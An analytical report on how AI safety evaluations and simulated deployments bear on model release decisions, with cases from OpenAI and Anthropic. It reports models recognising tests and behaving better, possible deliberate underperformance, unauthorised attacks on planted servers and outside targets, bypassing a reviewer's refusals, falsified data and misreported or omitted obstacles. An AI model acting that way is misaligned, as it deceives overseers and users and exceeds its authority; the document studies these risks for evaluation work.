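McNemar's test requires the number of tasks on which only one model received a flag, which can't be worked out from these totals. Even so, the totals make luck an unlikely explanation. If no task produced a flag for both models, the split is 73 to 34, and 107 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly less than once in 1,000 tries. Any overlap would make the evidence stronger, because it would remove equal numbers from both sides. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful if many came from the same projects.

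Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the calculation used for the 12 decisions, this is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks. A simulation of this size would almost certainly miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks.

OpenAI has checked earlier forecasts of this kind against later use of ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases. They compared the simulations with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which had caused trouble for earlier models. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts in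 7.

Its predictions of actual rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 that relied on this forecast would have released a model that exceeded the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

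These forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations, which are easier to simulate than coding tasks with many tools. For Codex, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo work from its own past deployment and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the original work. That supports the simulator, but reproducing a model's past behaviour is an easier test than forecasting how a new model will behave.

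Outside evaluators can't see a company's private logs, but they can start from public conversations. In the same study, simulations based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less. OpenAI reports that these predictions are weakest for technical tasks and for models acting as agents.

### When a system recognises the test

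A system that behaves better in tests than in use can pass a threshold it should fail. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like real use. Suppose a developer's threshold for deceptive behaviour is 10%, and a system deceives in 5% of tests. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the system will deceive in 25% of real uses. A system that passes in tests will also meet the threshold in real use only if tests understate the behaviour by no more than the gap between the test result and the threshold, which is 5 points here.

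Averaging more results can't show whether a system behaves differently in tests and in use. A system that never deceives in tests and always deceives in use averages 50% across both settings, the same as one that deceives half the time in each. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend repeating the test tasks in a form that resembles ordinary use, with the same version of the model, and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. If tests understate deception by 4 percentage points, the developer could lower its test limit from 10% to 6%. If they understate it by 20 points, no test result would be low enough to justify release. Where nobody can construct a realistic version of the task, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the claim about deployment as undetermined.

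*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model to show that adding more tests may not help either. In the model, a developer gives a coding system 1,000 tests and releases it only if it passes them all. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned and will put security holes in its code.

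- If a misaligned system does this in a fixed 1% of tasks, passing every test lowers the odds that the system is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.
- If a misaligned system recognises every test, it passes them all, and the risk stays at 50%.
- If it can't distinguish tests from real use but plans ahead, its best strategy may be to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and a system that passes has a risk of about 27%.

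A system that can identify only some real uses with certainty could misbehave in those and behave well the rest of the time. It would then pass any number of tests.

A good evaluation can also become worthless if systems recognise it. Evaluation D was worth 0.09 wrongful holds for a system with a 10% risk. If half of the unacceptable systems that would have failed D recognise it and pass, it fails only 30% of unacceptable systems, three times the rate among acceptable ones. A failure then raises the risk from 10% to exactly 25%, where holding and releasing are equally good, so D is worth nothing for that decision. A developer that saw D change few decisions might wrongly conclude that it duplicated the existing tests.

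Simulated deployments are harder to recognise than ordinary tests, at least in chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations, 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The Codex simulation was less convincing, since Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Even excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. But OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol, so the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that Astra didn't recognise the test.

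In separate tests for OpenAI, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that Astra expressed such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### What to report without outcomes

A developer that doesn't know which systems are unacceptable can still report how many decisions an added evaluation changed, in which direction, and why. Evaluation A changed 34 of 200 decisions, 22 from release to hold and 12 from hold to release. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 12% of the time, so A may not make the developer stricter in the long run. The report should also give how many decisions changed between reruns and how many systems the evaluation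 could have affected.

Reasons help readers judge which changes to take seriously. The developer's records might show the following:

| Reason for the change | Release to hold | Hold to release |
|---|---|---|
| Result on a danger that the baseline doesn't test | 8 | 0 |
| Conflict with an existing test of the same danger | 3 | 2 |
| Small shift in an estimated risk close to 25% | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 12 |

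The 21 changes in the third row look like those a rerun might cause. The 8 in the first row deserve a closer look because rerunning the baseline battery could not have revealed those results.

Whether A improves decisions depends on how many of the affected versions are unacceptable, which these counts don't show. At a 25% threshold, the new holds are worthwhile as a group if at least 6 of the 22 versions are unacceptable, and the new releases do no net harm if at most 3 of the 12 are. Reviewers can read the transcripts behind the 8 newly revealed results to judge whether 6 unacceptable versions is plausible.

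## Have added evaluations changed real release decisions?

Companies rarely publish what they would have decided without a particular evaluation, so outsiders have to infer its effect from system cards, announcements and press statements. Among the best-documented cases, test results very probably stopped one release, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In the other cases, they changed the conditions of a release, supported a decision that other evidence also supported, or did not change the decision.

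### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update.

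The automated tests, including those of behaviour, had generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked it, although people at the company had discussed the risk for a while.

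The users' reaction in the trial led OpenAI to release the update, which it had considered holding on the testers' word alone. It is much less clear that a sycophancy evaluation would have prevented the mistake. OpenAI overrode the testers' warning. It also had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches, and it might have treated a sycophancy score the same way. Afterwards the company committed to adding sycophancy evaluations and to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. The new evaluations might have had no effect without that change to the launch rules.

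The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial measured success partly by the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters could be expected to do well. OpenAI found evidence in real use that the trial had not provided. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and it started the full withdrawal the next day.

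### When tests no longer rule a danger out

Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill can show that a model doesn't need the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use several saturated tests to show this for Claude Opus 4.6, because the model scored too high on them. A survey of Anthropic's own staff influenced the decision to release the model at ASL-3.

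The survey was a kind of added evaluation, and it mattered because the question could no longer be settled by the existing tests. We can't tell from the release alone whether the survey changed the decision, because that depends on what Anthropic would have done if its staff had answered differently. The respondents also have a conflict of interest, since they work for the company that wants to release the model, but they have used it for real research, which few outsiders have.

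In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the ASL-3 release but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next model. One example was a test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic had not managed to draw out the model's full ability on the test, which undermined confidence in the result, and it had no substitute, so running the test may not have given it usable evidence.

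### A test built from an incident

Evaluations affected OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra a month before its release. In August 2026, preliminary results were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability, the higher of two levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards for models at that level during development as well as before deployment. OpenAI then paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

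The framework ties the finding to the action, so this is fairly good evidence that evaluations changed a decision, though the decision was about internal work. The evaluations were not the only cause, because OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

In September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but released it with restrictions. By OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a high-level goal.

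The benchmark of recent vulnerabilities that OpenAI had added over contamination concerns showed a large gap between its models. In OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 39.0% on it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5%, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the older version. But both versions mainly test whether a model can exploit known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. Expert assessments addressed the threshold more directly, finding that Astra, without production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers. OpenAI would therefore probably have reached the same classification without the new benchmark.

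The classification affected the terms of the release. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and at launch it refused advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing a working exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real.

OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident measures what a model does when it can't solve its assigned task. It uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model attacks a designated target to retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI planted a second flag on a nearby internal software server with a security hole. The model isn't authorized to attack that server, and a well-aligned model should leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail.

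The release announcement reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. The card also reports two related tests.

| Behaviour at maximum effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted server | 55.4% | 0% |
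| Retries or bypasses an action that an automatic reviewer refused | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |

A test built in response to an incident raises the suspicion that the developer also trained the model on that test. OpenAI states that it did not build training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident. Its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, and the test was meant to show whether the effect carried over. OpenAI added this explanation to the card on 9 September, six days after publishing it. OpenAI built the other two tests after Astra had finished training, so their separation from training is clearer.

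The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an outside evaluator, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its methods included inventing identities to win software developers' trust and slip malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so UK AISI is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

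Apollo Research's results favoured Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100.

OpenAI comes closest to saying whether the incident-based test changed the release decision when it discusses a different problem. Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor for misbehaviour, which counted against release. OpenAI writes that its alignment evaluations showed better respect for restrictions, "which make us confident in still deploying this model". The alignment evaluations as a group seem to have outweighed the monitoring problem.

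Even without the incident-based test, OpenAI would still have had the other two comparisons in the table and the deployment simulation. These all supported release, so the decision would probably have been the same. A bad score on the test might have changed it, since OpenAI had introduced alignment evaluations that could block a model's internal use. But the card's description of these evaluations includes no score that would have blocked Astra.

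A test that clearly distinguishes two models may still be a poor guide to how often either would misbehave in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a lot about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production. This supports using such a test to compare Astra with Sol, but gives less support to a rule that blocks any model whose rate of misbehavior in the test exceeds a fixed limit.

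### A model held back and a model released

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that it also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, for example by using outside tools and services without permission.

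Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these two problems as the reason for the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so evaluations that measured only persistence would have made it look like an improvement. Tests of scope and honesty were needed to show the downside.

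OpenAI's cancelled release is the closest case to a documented move from release to hold. The company had planned the release, its tests found specific faults, and the person in charge of safety named those faults when the company cancelled. But OpenAI was already under pressure to slow down. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Without that pressure, the same test results might not have stopped the release.

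It is also uncertain whether an added evaluation made the difference or the battery of tests as a whole did. Jain's statement includes no scores, limits or test names. The tests presumably included some of the scope tests that OpenAI had built for Astra. If so, they helped stop a release after probably having no effect on the previous one.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, if a user asks for a program to be fixed and tested and the testing tool fails, the model may report the fix without mentioning the failure. OpenAI already had a test for this problem, called Blocker Deception, which is listed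 in the contents of its 7 October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the models and said it was investigating the cause of the omissions. But when early tests found that the models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) less well than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. It also tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help, which it acknowledges makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

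Poor reporting to users counted against GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November despite a decline in reporting to users. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.1 Astra also overstepped its authority, whereas GPT-6.2 was close to GPT-6 Astra on the tests of agents at work. The decline in reporting may also have been smaller for GPT-6.2. But OpenAI published no limit, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 passed a fixed standard, narrowly or comfortably, or whether OpenAI decided that its benefits outweighed the fault. Those benefits were substantial. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

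### Threshold evaluations and "informational" ones

OpenAI now sorts the evaluations in its reports on dangerous capabilities partly by the role they play. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the three areas that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI development). For each area, the card has one or more sections of evaluations for assessing a particular threshold and a separate section headed "Additional informational assessments".

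| Area | Thresholds with their own evaluations | Level reached by GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High and Critical | High |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | High |

The distinction helps a reader see which tests might have changed a classification, but it doesn't supply the rule. The cybersecurity heading is also worded more cautiously than the others. It describes evaluations used "to inform the assessment" of the Critical threshold instead of simply to assess it, which leaves room for judgement about how much any one test counts.

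A different classification doesn't always change the release decision. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol didn't. thezvi lists five tests for this area, ranging from finding out why a research experiment failed to reducing the training time of a small language model. OpenAI released both models on the same day and describes the safeguards on both as its strongest yet. The higher classification seems to have had more effect on OpenAI's internal use of Astra. Before expanding that use, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks.

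The "informational" label is most troublesome when those assessments disagree with the threshold evaluations. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra, with slightly lower results at the High level and slightly higher ones at the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, had mixed results, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Going by thezvi's section numbers, both outside evaluations were under the informational heading.

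Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is speculation, though GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. If it did underperform deliberately, an outside evaluation with an unfamiliar design could be the most valuable one in the set, and a developer that never let such a result affect the classification would waste it. The heading alone doesn't establish that OpenAI does this. The company has begun preparing for models that reach the Critical level in biology, and the informational results may well inform that work.

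The tests that seem to have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra belong to neither class. The framework's three tracked areas do not include deceiving users or exceeding authority. In the 2025 update, OpenAI listed some related problems, such as deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, as research categories that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. So the only outright hold among these cases came from alignment evaluations, for which OpenAI has published no thresholds comparable to High and Critical.

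### What company reports leave out

Critics argued in 2025 that AI companies publish evaluation results without saying which results would have changed their conclusions. Releases since then mostly support this criticism, though OpenAI has partly answered it by defining its capability thresholds in words and linking them to safeguards. Sol attacked the planted server in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none, but readers still don't know whether 5% would have been acceptable.

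The reports sometimes omit details needed to interpret a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, including how many questions it has. Astra's error rate on it was 4.2% and Sol's was 12.2%. If the benchmark had 50 questions, two equally good models would differ by at least 8 percentage points about one time in seven. If it had 1,000, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

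Reuel and Hardy also described how companies can raise their scores by rerunning evaluations under different conditions. Published scores do vary, and it is hard for outsiders to check why. In September OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39.0% on its benchmark of vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. In November, according to Infobae, it reported a score of 31.5% for the same model on a test using browser vulnerabilities disclosed in those months. The test or the settings may have changed. If a developer's limit lay between the two scores, the choice of set-up would determine whether the model exceeded it.

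What counts as a failure matters just as much. In the system card, Sol fails the automatic-review test 5% of the time. The release announcement gives a rate of 0.29% on what appears to be the same test. That figure matches the share of runs in which Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up, and excludes runs in which it only retried a refused action. Sol would meet a 1% limit only under the announcement's count.

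Proposals from 2026 would address these gaps. *From More to Better*, for example, calls for every evaluation to have a clear role in decisions. For Blocker Deception, a written statement of that role could be short. To use invented figures, OpenAI might have written before testing GPT-6.2 that it would hold back a model that concealed obstacles in more than 10% of tasks, release one that did so in 5% to 10% only with an automatic check on its reports, and release one below 5% normally. A company might have good reasons to depart from its limits after seeing the transcripts, but it would then have to explain why, and readers could see that the decision had not followed the test result.

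### No published NRI or net benefit

Nobody appears to have published a net reclassification improvement or a net benefit for real AI release decisions. The medical evidence for these measures is extensive, but the case for using them on AI releases rests on the similarity between medical and release decisions, not on a direct test.

The public cases can't supply the missing data. GPT-4o is the only case in which the developer has called the release a mistake. With a single unacceptable system, a battery's sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, and changing the decision on that system would move the NRI by a full point. Nobody can classify GPT-6.1 Astra as acceptable or unacceptable, because OpenAI never released it. These cases are also public partly because something went wrong or a company wanted to explain itself, so they are a poor sample of release decisions.

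Developers could do better with their internal records. OpenAI requires models in the Astra class to pass alignment evaluations before its staff can use them widely as coding agents, and it then monitors what the models do. It presumably makes this decision for more versions than it releases. If it recorded what it would have decided with and without each evaluation, it could use the monitoring to see the outcomes for the versions it approved. It would still need another source of outcomes, such as a simulated deployment, for the versions it blocked.
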